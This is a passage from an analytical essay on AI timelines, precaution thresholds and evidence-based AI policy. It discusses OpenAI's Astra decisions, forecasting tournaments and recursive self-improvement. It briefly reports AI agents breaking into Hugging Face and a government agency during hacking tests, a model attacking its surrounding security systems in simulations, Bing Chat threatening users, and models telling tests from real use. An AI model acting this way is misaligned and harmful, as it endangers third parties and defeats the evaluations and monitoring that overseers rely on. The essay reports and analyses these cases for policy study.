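| Metaculus, first general AI system | One system passes a longer test using text, images and sound, answers expert questions, writes programs and directs a robot that assembles a model car | October 2032 |
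| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

The institute's standard is harder in one respect, because AI has to outperform very good professionals in every such occupation, whereas Metaculus uses a short list of tests. But the second Metaculus question also requires work with a robot, which the institute leaves out. The definitions therefore can't easily explain the whole gap of 15 years or more. The forecasters probably also disagree about how fast AI is improving, and people who choose to forecast AI on a website may be more optimistic about it than others.

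Nobody can check these dates yet, but some shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. In late 2021 Christiano gave AI about an 8 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 per cent. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median superforecaster gave it 2.3 per cent and the median AI expert 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. One surprising result doesn't prove that anyone's forecast was unreasonable, and it favours Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's by a likelihood ratio of only about two. But the institute concluded in 2026 that recent results across other benchmarks also suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

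The comments under Aaronson's *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, his 2009 post about the conversation, contain two more forecasts that people can now check. One reader asked what human intelligence could do that computers were unlikely to do within twenty years. Aaronson replied, "Write your comment." Language models could write such a comment well before the twenty years were up. Another reader, Vladimir Levin, said he would conclude that very advanced AI might be closer than it looked if, within ten years, he could tell his car to take him downtown in rush hour and it did so flawlessly. No car could do that by 2019. By 2026 driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities, but only within areas their operators had chosen.

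Simon and other famous early forecasters expected human-level ability far too soon, whereas the recent errors have mostly been the opposite, with many forecasters of the 2020s expecting particular test results too late. The same experts' errors about benchmarks are a reason to move the institute's date of 2050 earlier only if better test results bring AI proportionately closer to doing people's jobs. The early successes in translation and game playing did not bring human-level AI as close as researchers of the time expected.

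## How much evidence is enough to act on

Companies and governments have to make decisions about AI while forecasters still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive. They may need less evidence to act on a forecast than to believe it. A homeowner who doesn't believe her house will burn down insures it against fire because the premium is small compared with the price of a new house.

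### The threshold for a precaution

Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, and that without it the loss has a probability of p. Someone who takes the precaution pays C whatever happens. Someone who doesn't should expect to lose p × L on average. The precaution is therefore worth taking when:

C < p × L, or p > C / L

Suppose a company is about to release a model that might be able to break into hospital computers. If it can, criminals will use it to do $500 million of damage. Extra safeguards would prevent this and cost $10 million, so the threshold for adding them is a 10 / 500, or 2 per cent, chance that the model has the ability. The company's engineers think the chance is 5 per cent, which makes the expected loss without safeguards $25 million. The company should therefore pay for the safeguards, even though its engineers think the model probably can't break in.

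Few precautions work perfectly. If the safeguards would prevent only a fraction r of the damage, the threshold rises to C / (r × L). Safeguards that prevented a quarter of the damage would be worth buying only if its probability were above 8 per cent, so the engineers' 5 per cent would no longer be enough. Someone arguing for a particular precaution therefore has to show that it would reduce the danger, as well as that the danger is real.

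The formula also assumes that losing 500 million dollars is exactly 50 times as bad as losing 10 million. If the larger loss would ruin the company, the company should act at a lower probability than the formula gives. Homeowners buy insurance for the same reason, even though they pay insurers more, on average, than they get back.

### Waiting for better evidence

The company could test the model first and buy the safeguards only if the test shows that it is dangerous. Suppose the test costs nothing and is always right. Let q be the chance that, if the model is dangerous, the whole loss happens before the result arrives. The expected cost of waiting is then:

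p × [q × L + (1 − q) × C]

| Choice | Expected cost (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| Never buy the safeguards | 25 |
| Buy them now | 10 |
| Wait, if the loss can't happen before the result | 0.5 |
| Wait, with a 10 per cent chance that it happens first | 2.95 |
| Wait, with a 50 per cent chance that it happens first | 12.75 |

Waiting is the cheapest choice if q is below about 39 per cent. The company can reduce q to zero by withholding the model until the test is finished, but it loses sales in the meantime. People who say "wait for the evidence" may therefore mean opposite things, depending on whether they want the risky activity to continue during the wait.

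A less reliable test is worth less. Suppose the test never raises a false alarm but detects only 80 per cent of dangerous models. A clean result lowers the engineers' estimate of the danger from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent, which is below the threshold, so the company can do without the safeguards. If the test detects only half of dangerous models, a clean result leaves the probability at about 2.6 per cent, which is still above the threshold. The company should buy the safeguards whatever the result, so it has no reason to wait for the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier, so testers could become more likely to miss a dangerous ability.

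For human-level AI, the value of waiting for more evidence depends on how much warning people would get. If progress is as gradual as Hanson expected, they would have time to watch early systems and respond. If it is as sudden as Yudkowsky expected, conclusive evidence might arrive too late to use, and people would have to decide based on what they knew beforehand.

### Who has to prove what

If the evidence is inconclusive when a decision is due, the burden of proof determines which side loses. Each side in the AI dispute can assign that burden to the other. A sceptic can say that anyone who predicts a machine unlike all earlier ones is making the unusual claim and must support it. Someone who fears the machine can reply that its builders would impose the risk on everybody else and must show that it is safe.

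The law places the burden of proof on different sides in different cases. Under American law, a company that wants to sell a new drug has to show that it is safe and effective. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative, in the United States. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the Food and Drug Administration, didn't have to prove that the drug was harmful. She kept asking for better evidence of safety, and the company eventually gave up. In other countries the drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. In a criminal trial, by contrast, the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. If it fails, the defendant goes free, even without offering any evidence.

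The two rules reflect different views about which mistake is worse. The English judge William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and p is the probability of guilt, the expected harm is 10 × (1 − p) from convicting and p from acquitting. A court should then convict only if p is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Drug regulators worry more about approving a harmful drug than about delaying a good one, although the delay harms patients who could have used it.

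An AI developer may expose millions of people to a risk, as a drug company may, while a ban on AI takes away a freedom, as a prison sentence does. But drug companies can run trials on a few volunteers before they sell anything, and nobody can run such a trial on a machine that doesn't exist. Insisting on proof of safety before researchers may even work towards human-level AI is therefore a demand for particular proof, like a sceptic's insistence on seeing the finished machine.

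A claim can fall short of a burden of proof and still be probable. A court that acquits because it is only 80 per cent sure of guilt has good reason to think that the defendant did it. Similarly, a sceptic may persuade a government that advocates of regulation haven't met their burden without showing that the AI they fear is unlikely.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 asked for an international review of the evidence on advanced AI. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Acting early on limited evidence may lead to ineffective or unnecessary measures, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared, and a sudden jump in AI ability could even make it impossible to reduce the harm.

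Bengio and colleagues kept the dilemma in the 2026 edition but described the risk of acting early a little differently, warning that governments could entrench measures that don't work. This adds to the simple formula, because a bad rule does more harm if a government can't easily repeal it. A temporary measure therefore needs less evidence than a permanent one.

Neither edition recommends a particular decision to governments. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) had already left policymakers to judge how cautious to be about ambiguous risks. Scientists can help estimate p, q and the effect of a precaution, but how bad a loss is and who should pay to prevent it are partly political questions.

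The 2025 edition mentioned two kinds of arrangement that might ease the dilemma. Some let developers carry on until new evidence of a risk appears, and then require action. Others require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model, as drug companies must do before selling a drug.

Many AI companies have adopted the first kind as if-then commitments, in which they say in advance what they will do if a model shows a certain ability. Twelve companies published or updated such plans in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. People who disagree about whether the ability will ever appear can still agree on a plan, because the doubters give up little if they are right. The plan fails if testers miss the ability, or if it appears too suddenly for the company to prepare the safeguards.

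### When governments ask for more evidence

In 2024 California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. He wrote that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. That was true of observed harm, but it left out the indirect evidence. The same year, the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that a policy that commits a government heavily should meet a high standard of evidence.

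Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that such demands can stop the evidence from appearing. Companies have much of it and choose what to publish. Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened users after its release in 2023, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #82* describes a more serious case, in which the Australian prime minister announced in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had hacked into a government agency in June. For about three months, members of the public who wanted to see such an attack before supporting any precaution had no way of knowing that one had happened.

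Casper and colleagues add that a dangerous system may work well until it fails. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart in 1986. A shuttle with a 1 in 20 chance of disaster on every flight would still complete nine missions in a row about 63 per cent of the time, so Challenger's record was only weak evidence of safety.

They also compare today's calls for evidence with the tobacco industry's. In 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, a cancer doctor advised Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

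The tobacco comparison shows that an industry can misuse a demand for evidence. It is less useful for judging AI, because the evidence against tobacco was already strong, while the evidence that future AI will cause a catastrophe is much weaker. It also leaves out false alarms. In 1977, American regulators proposed banning the sweetener saccharin after rats fed large amounts of it developed bladder cancer. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label. Researchers later found that the tumours came from a process that doesn't occur in people. The mistaken warning had done fairly little harm, and Congress dropped it in 2000.

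Casper and colleagues similarly distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company can sell. Process rules govern how developers do it, for example by making them register large models, report accidents or let outsiders assess the risks. A lack of evidence may be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, which would produce the missing evidence. Process rules also usually cost less, so a lower probability of harm is enough to justify them.

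In February 2025, governments had yet to fully adopt many such rules. Of the seven jurisdictions that Casper and colleagues examined, only the European Union had a law that fully required developers to report serious incidents, and none fully required independent risk assessments. Developers may object that 15 new requirements would be a heavy burden. Casper and colleagues answer that the leading companies have already promised to do much of this work, but this is less convincing for a small company with no staff to do it. Others may fear that disclosure will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that if it did, it would be because the information had persuaded people.

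Bommasani and a larger group of researchers returned to the subject in July 2025. They acknowledged that industries had used calls for evidence to justify doing nothing, and urged governments to speed up the production of evidence. They wanted more testing before release, more reporting of harm afterwards, and legal protection for independent researchers. The two groups now support many of the same process rules but may still disagree about expensive restrictions.

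People may disagree about what counts as evidence. Bommasani's group pointed out that health officials rely mainly on trials and observations, whereas economic officials also accept forecasts based on theory. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) counts prediction and modelling as evidence, alongside observed harm. Under that definition, a government can act on evidence before an accident happens.

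### Probabilities that nobody can check

The formula for a precaution requires a probability, but there may be no good way to estimate one for the worst dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should ignore estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from the records of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk of a huge asteroid impact from physics and from how often small asteroids hit the Earth. Extinction by AI has no good reference class and no tested theory, so forecasters have to rely on judgement.

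AI experts and forecasters differ widely on the risk of human extinction from AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the risk by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the experts gave 12 per cent or more, and a quarter gave 0.25 per cent or less. These differences remained after the participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

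A forecaster's record on other questions can't settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1 per cent and so exaggerates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of ten thousand. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better, because very few questions concern events that rare and the difference in score on each is small.

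Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI. They argue that when a state limits people's freedom, it owes them a justification that doesn't depend on beliefs they could reasonably reject. They also think restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. They want governments to refuse such restrictions and to choose policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

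Aryeh Englander, who has studied AI risk for a doctorate, replied under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is also hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it. He was happy with policies that help if the risk is low, but thought they should also help if it is high. The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that the number of deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low estimate of extinction risk, but that this number describes present systems, while people are worried about future ones. The high estimates being unreliable is not evidence that the true risk is low.

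A government also can't avoid the question by refusing to name a number. If it turns down a precaution because of the cost, it is acting as if the probability were below the threshold. In a piece on the newsletter of the psychologist Gary Marcus, Englander suggested starting with the decision, by working out how high the risk would have to be to justify a particular measure. The medians from the tournament show why this helps:

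| Cost of the precaution, as a share of the loss | At the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent | At the AI experts' 3 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | Worth taking | Worth taking |
| 1 per cent | Not worth taking | Worth taking |
| 5 per cent | Not worth taking | Not worth taking |

The two groups' disagreement affects the decision only in the middle row. These results assume that the precaution removes the danger completely. If it removed only a tenth of the danger, the thresholds would be ten times as high, and the superforecasters' median would not justify any of the three precautions.

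Some decisions don't require an exact probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that expert judgement may be the best evidence available, but notes that analysts can ask experts for things other than a probability. They could ask for a range, for example. If everyone agreed that the risk was between 0.25 and 12 per cent, analysts could approve the cheapest precaution in the table and reject one that cost a fifth of the loss. The range would not settle whether to take a precaution that cost 5 per cent.

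Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing when they warn about losses that people treat as practically infinite, such as all the lives that extinction would prevent. As L grows, C / L approaches zero, and almost any precaution seems worth taking, however unlikely the danger. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to believe in God. The same reasoning could justify building AI as fast as possible, in case it prevents some other kind of extinction, so it gives no useful guidance about AI.

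Their point about legitimacy also holds despite the replies. A person can use the formula to decide what is worth doing by her own estimate, but a government also burdens people who don't share its estimate. But people who fear AI can make the same complaint, because a government that permits a risky project exposes them to a danger they haven't accepted, based on someone else's low estimate of it.

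### What OpenAI did in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI has published its reasons for several decisions of this kind. Its December 2023 Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, including High and Critical, and ties stronger precautions to them.

| Decision | Evidence at the time | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology, July 2025 | Tests could not exclude serious help to novices | Act unless tests rule out the danger |
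| Treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, February 2026 | Tests could not exclude a High level | Act unless tests rule out the danger |
| Pausing some work on Astra, 7 August 2026 | Early tests could not exclude a Critical level | Act unless tests rule out the danger |
| Pausing some training for two weeks, summer 2026 | OpenAI's agents had broken into another company | Act after harm occurs |
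| Classifying Astra as Critical, 1 September 2026 | Astra had built working attacks on protected systems | Wait for direct evidence of the ability |
| Approving Astra for release, September 2026 | Astra's safeguards had done well in tests | Release if the developer judges the risk low enough |

Other developers besides OpenAI have acted on inconclusive tests. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This standard puts the burden of proof on the developer, but it still relies on precursor evidence. Nobody can rule out every danger from any program, so a company needs some sign of ability, such as high test scores, before "cannot rule out" is a good reason to act. A machine that nobody has built cannot be tested, and without any such sign the same reasoning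 would apply to every research project.

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model is the clearest example of a company acting before it had reached a conclusion. After a few days of tests, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra has reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it also planned to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were ready, as its framework required.

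OpenAI firmly concluded 25 days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra was Critical. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. Since Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI made a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests run by experts, it also escaped from a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. OpenAI had needed less evidence to start the precautions than to reach this conclusion.

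The two-week pause, by contrast, followed actual harm. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model took part, but not Astra. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, below the level that prompted the special measures for Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring had not covered every test and training run in which models used tools. The company believes that the safeguards on its public products, which it had not applied to the test, would have prevented the attack.

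OpenAI also cited the early evidence about Astra as a reason for slowing down, so its response that month was only partly a reaction to the breach. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August while it strengthened its security and looked for more evidence that its models behave as intended. These precautions caused delays, and monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing as the work it monitors.

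OpenAI had to decide whether Astra was safe enough to release. It reported that in tests of attempts to get round restrictions on hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. OpenAI also simulated the conditions of the Hugging Face breach, without the usual safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56 per cent of those tests, and Astra never did. This evidence is useful, but it would be weaker if Astra could detect that it was being tested.

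A drug company has to convince a regulator, whereas OpenAI applied its own standard to its own model. Bengio and colleagues had noted in February that no established mechanism exists for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. However, OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, so a wrong judgement would probably do less damage while evidence from real use came in.

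## Whether new evidence ends the disagreement

New evidence led OpenAI to change its plans for Astra within weeks. People who argue about what machines will ever do can take much longer to change their minds, but a few recorded their expectations clearly enough for others to check.

### Caplan, Aaronson and Yudkowsky

Caplan had said in a 2013 post that he would believe in such things when he saw them. He later gave ChatGPT his autumn 2022 midterm exam in labour economics, and it scored 31 out of 100, a D. In *AI Bet!* (2023), he wrote that at least 95 per cent of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and that enthusiasm for AI looked to him like mass hysteria. He made a bet with Matthew Barnett, who then studied AI trends at Epoch AI. Caplan would give an AI his six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029, and Barnett would win if it got an A on at least five. Barnett agreed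 to pay his $500 in advance.

Three months later OpenAI had released GPT-4, and one of Caplan's readers gave it the same exam. It scored 73, an A, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan described his surprise and dismay in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* (2023). He first suspected that GPT-4 had seen the answers, because he had discussed the exam on his blog, but knowledgeable friends told him its training data was no newer than ChatGPT's. Partly to rule out luck, he then gave GPT-4 his latest exam. It got another A, as he reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (2023). He wrote that AI enthusiasts had cried wolf for decades, but that GPT-4 was the wolf and he had seen it himself. By early 2025 a prediction market put his chance of winning the bet at 7 per cent.

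Caplan had asked for direct evidence of one ability and changed his mind about that ability when he got it. The result should have had less effect on his broader view of whether AI would live up to its promises. If 95 per cent of new technologies disappoint, the odds that AI is an exception start at 1 to 19. To reach even odds, he would need evidence that is 19 times as likely to appear if AI lives up to its promises as it is if AI disappoints. Good exam results are probably weaker than that, since a program could pass economics exams and still be of little use to employers. They are weaker still as evidence about superintelligence, the subject of his 2013 post.

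In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* (2023), Barnett was surprised that Caplan had been unimpressed by ChatGPT's original D, because people had long thought it extremely hard to make a computer understand even basic sentences. Caplan was comparing ChatGPT with his students. Barnett's comparison with earlier programs gave the better forecast, because it showed how fast programs were improving.

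Barnett had been too cautious about AI himself. He and Tamay Besiroglu had bet against people who expected rapid progress. In a comment on the prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, someone who appears to be one of the two admitted that his timelines had been too long and that he hadn't noticed he would lose if past trends continued.

In 2009, Aaronson guessed that AI was a few thousand years away. In June 2022, he announced that he would spend a year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety. In his March 2023 blog post *Why Am I Not Terrified of AI?*, he wrote that every week events made a mockery of people who confidently said what AI would never do, or would not do for centuries. His own guess had been similar, but he had never been confident in it, so it was easy to give up. Because the guess was vague, its failure also reveals little about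 the reasoning behind it.

Yudkowsky had to revise a view about how AI would be built. In 2008 he favoured programs that people wrote directly, and he later doubted that engineers could reach human-level AI by enlarging the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT. In March 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 had gone further than he expected that method to go. He said he had been wrong about what happens when engineers keep adding layers to these networks, and therefore didn't know what the next model could do.

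He didn't become less worried about superintelligence, and his critics could fairly ask why. His argument that a very capable machine would be dangerous doesn't depend on how the machine is built, so being wrong about the method needn't count against it. But he had been confident about the method on theoretical grounds too. When one of a person's theoretical predictions fails, they should trust the others somewhat less unless they can explain why those are more secure.

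### Eight weeks of argument about risk

These three people were surprised and chose for themselves how to respond. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more systematic test in April and May 2023, although it concerned the risk from AI, not whether people can build it. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024) recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about that risk. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and others who knew the field well. They were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by the wider effective altruism community.

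Sceptical and concerned participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning that humanity would go extinct or collapse without recovering. For eight weeks they argued on an online forum and in video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

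| Group | Median forecast at the start | Median forecast at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10 per cent | 0.12 per cent |
| Concerned participants | 25 per cent | 20 per cent |

Even this small change had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. The remaining disagreement doesn't seem to come from misunderstanding, since both groups summarized the other side's best arguments well in a final survey.

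Rosenberg and his colleagues also wanted to know what evidence would bring the groups together. They and the participants collected about 250 ideas for questions that would be answered by 2030. Every two weeks the organisers turned about eleven of the most promising into precise questions, and participants spent up to ten minutes on each. They spent about an hour on each of four questions. For every question, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and the risk of catastrophe if the answer was "yes". The organisers used these estimates and each participant's current estimate of the risk to calculate the risk after a "no". For example, if someone puts the risk at 20 per cent, gives a "yes" a 35 per cent chance and would then put the risk at 28 per cent, they must put it at 15.7 per cent after a "no", because 0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7 = 20.

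The table gives the median answers to five of the questions. Alignment means making an AI's goals match those its makers intend.

| What might happen by 2030 | Chance, according to sceptics | Chance, according to the concerned | Sceptics' risk if it happens | Concerned participants' risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
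| The median superforecaster gives AI at least a 5% chance of causing extinction by 2100 | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 3% | 20% | 0.1% | 6% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group agree that a theoretical solution to alignment should work | 5% | 5% | 0.1% | 2% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average from 2023 to 2030 | 10% | 25% | 0.1% | 25% |

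The first question was expected to reduce disagreement the most. In the report's typical pair of opponents, the sceptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2 per cent and the concerned participant put it at 22.9 per cent. A "yes" would widen the gap to about 30 percentage points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic would hardly move, while a "no" would narrow it to about 19 points. Since both thought "no" more likely, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close about 5 per cent of the gap on average, mostly because concerned people would become less worried if testers found nothing.

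Some evidence would drive the groups further apart. One concerned participant put the risk at 30 per cent and saw a 20 per cent chance that the alignment researchers would halve their estimates. This participant would lower their own estimate to 15 per cent if that happened and raise it to about 34 per cent if it didn't. The corresponding sceptic put the risk at practically zero and wouldn't change that estimate in either case. Since the researchers will probably not halve their estimates, the gap is likely to widen.

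The sceptics' low starting estimates limited how far one could expect any question to move them. If someone puts the risk at 0.1 per cent, she cannot consistently think there is more than a 10 per cent chance that she will later put it at 1 per cent or more, because 10 per cent of 1 per cent is 0.1 per cent. The organisers may also have missed better questions, and they didn't ask what participants would think if several surprising things happened together. So 5 per cent is an estimate for one good question, and all the evidence of the next few years might have a larger effect.

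### What lay beneath the disagreement

The two groups largely agreed that people would build something close to human-level AI. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 an AI would exceed human mental performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88 per cent. They also gave similar chances, 30 and 40 per cent, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

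Rosenberg and colleagues thought much of the remaining disagreement came from views about evidence in general. The sceptics believed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight, and started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often been fatal to less intelligent ones. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would kill everyone, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that people would survive alongside machines much cleverer than they are.

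One participant, under the alias Teshi, described how this choice affects the arithmetic. If a catastrophe requires five independent things to go wrong, each with an even chance, the risk is about 3 per cent. If survival instead requires five independent things to go right, each with an even chance, the risk is about 97 per cent. Debating any single step can't settle which list to start from.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different method, using an algorithm to map the arguments that prominent optimists and pessimists made on Lex Fridman's podcast. It found that the two groups disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, and much less about morals. That should eventually make the disagreement easier to resolve, because forecasts can be checked against what happens.

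Beliefs can also change little in disputes outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34 per cent reported a change, 24 per cent reported none, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. Some of them had learned when each side's theory holds, which is useful even if neither side gives up. Rosenberg's participants had only arguments and forecasts, with no experiment to run together, so they had less chance to learn this kind of thing.

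Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offered a less flattering explanation for the similar stalemate in the institute's 2022 tournament. They thought the stalemate would be puzzling if people followed Bayes' rule, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when nobody will soon prove them wrong.

Some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts can now be compared with what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) checked 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. On four measures of AI progress, including the Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and subject experts had given them 24.6 per cent. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters, who were more sceptical,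 had underestimated it more. However, both groups had overestimated progress in green technology, and their accuracy across all the questions checked was nearly identical.

The institute also compared participants' accuracy with their views of long-term risk and found no significant correlation. The Olympiad result therefore doesn't show that the concerned participants are right about extinction. But it is a good reason for superforecasters to shorten their timelines, and their long timelines partly explain their low estimates of the risk by 2100.

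### AI that improves AI

The dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky about self-improving machines is now partly about measurements. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, replied on its blog in about January 2018 that machine design might show diminishing returns, as computer chess does, and that people who expected an explosion had the burden of proving otherwise.

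By 2026 nobody needed to prove that AI can help with the work. *An AI skeptic's case for recursive self-improvement* treats it as certain that AI can write short programs and accepts that self-improvement may already have started, but it still lists reasons to doubt that this will lead to an intelligence explosion.

Some of the confusion comes from the term "recursive self-improvement". Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses it for everything from people doing almost all the research with a little help from AI to AI doing most of it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Under Forethought's broad definition, that claim is easy to defend, and a sceptic could agree with it and still expect no intelligence explosion.

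The more important question is whether the feedback makes progress faster and faster. In a paper published the same month, more than twenty researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, reasoned from trends and from the mechanism. According to Exame, they wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam looked for acceleration in results instead, and read the scores of successive models on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat.

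Each side can point to a measurement. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Meanwhile, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. It rose at a similar rate, about 16 points a year, over the roughly thirteen months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

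These figures are compatible. If Claude's 26 per cent of the work took no time and the other 74 per cent went at its old speed, the whole would go 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. That would raise 14 points a year to about 19. The true effect must be smaller, since people still supervise Claude's work and its share was tiny until the spring. Many of the models that Epoch had measured by September were also under development before the spring. Someone who expects an explosion and someone who doesn't should both have predicted roughly the score that Epoch found, so it is weak evidence for either view.

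The same calculation gives a maximum speed-up of 2 when AI does half the work and 10 when it does nine-tenths, which would make an effect much easier to see. Whether the speed-up lasted would depend on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose the next doubling in ability takes twelve months. If each later doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, any number of them will fit into five years, at least until they reach a physical limit. If each takes 20 per cent more, the tenth alone will take more than five years. The two schedules would already be 14 months apart after three doublings.

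Faster progress on an index wouldn't be enough to show feedback, because companies are also buying more computing power. A better test is how much computing a model needs to reach a fixed score. If that amount falls faster each year as AI does more of the research, and larger staffs or bigger experiments can't explain the change, Naam's side should take it as strong evidence of feedback. If AI does most of the research for two or three years and the amount falls no faster than before, the other side should conclude that returns diminish as Princeton CITP expected.

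Rosenberg's participants had considered an extreme version of this test in 2023. They forecast whether the computing needed to match the best result on a major benchmark would fall a hundredfold within a single month before 2030. Nearly all agreed that this would be a bad sign, and many thought it would suggest that AI was improving itself. The median concerned participant gave it a 15 per cent chance and the median sceptic 2 per cent. They will learn very little if it doesn't happen, since even the concerned group doesn't expect it.

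### Two tests of good faith

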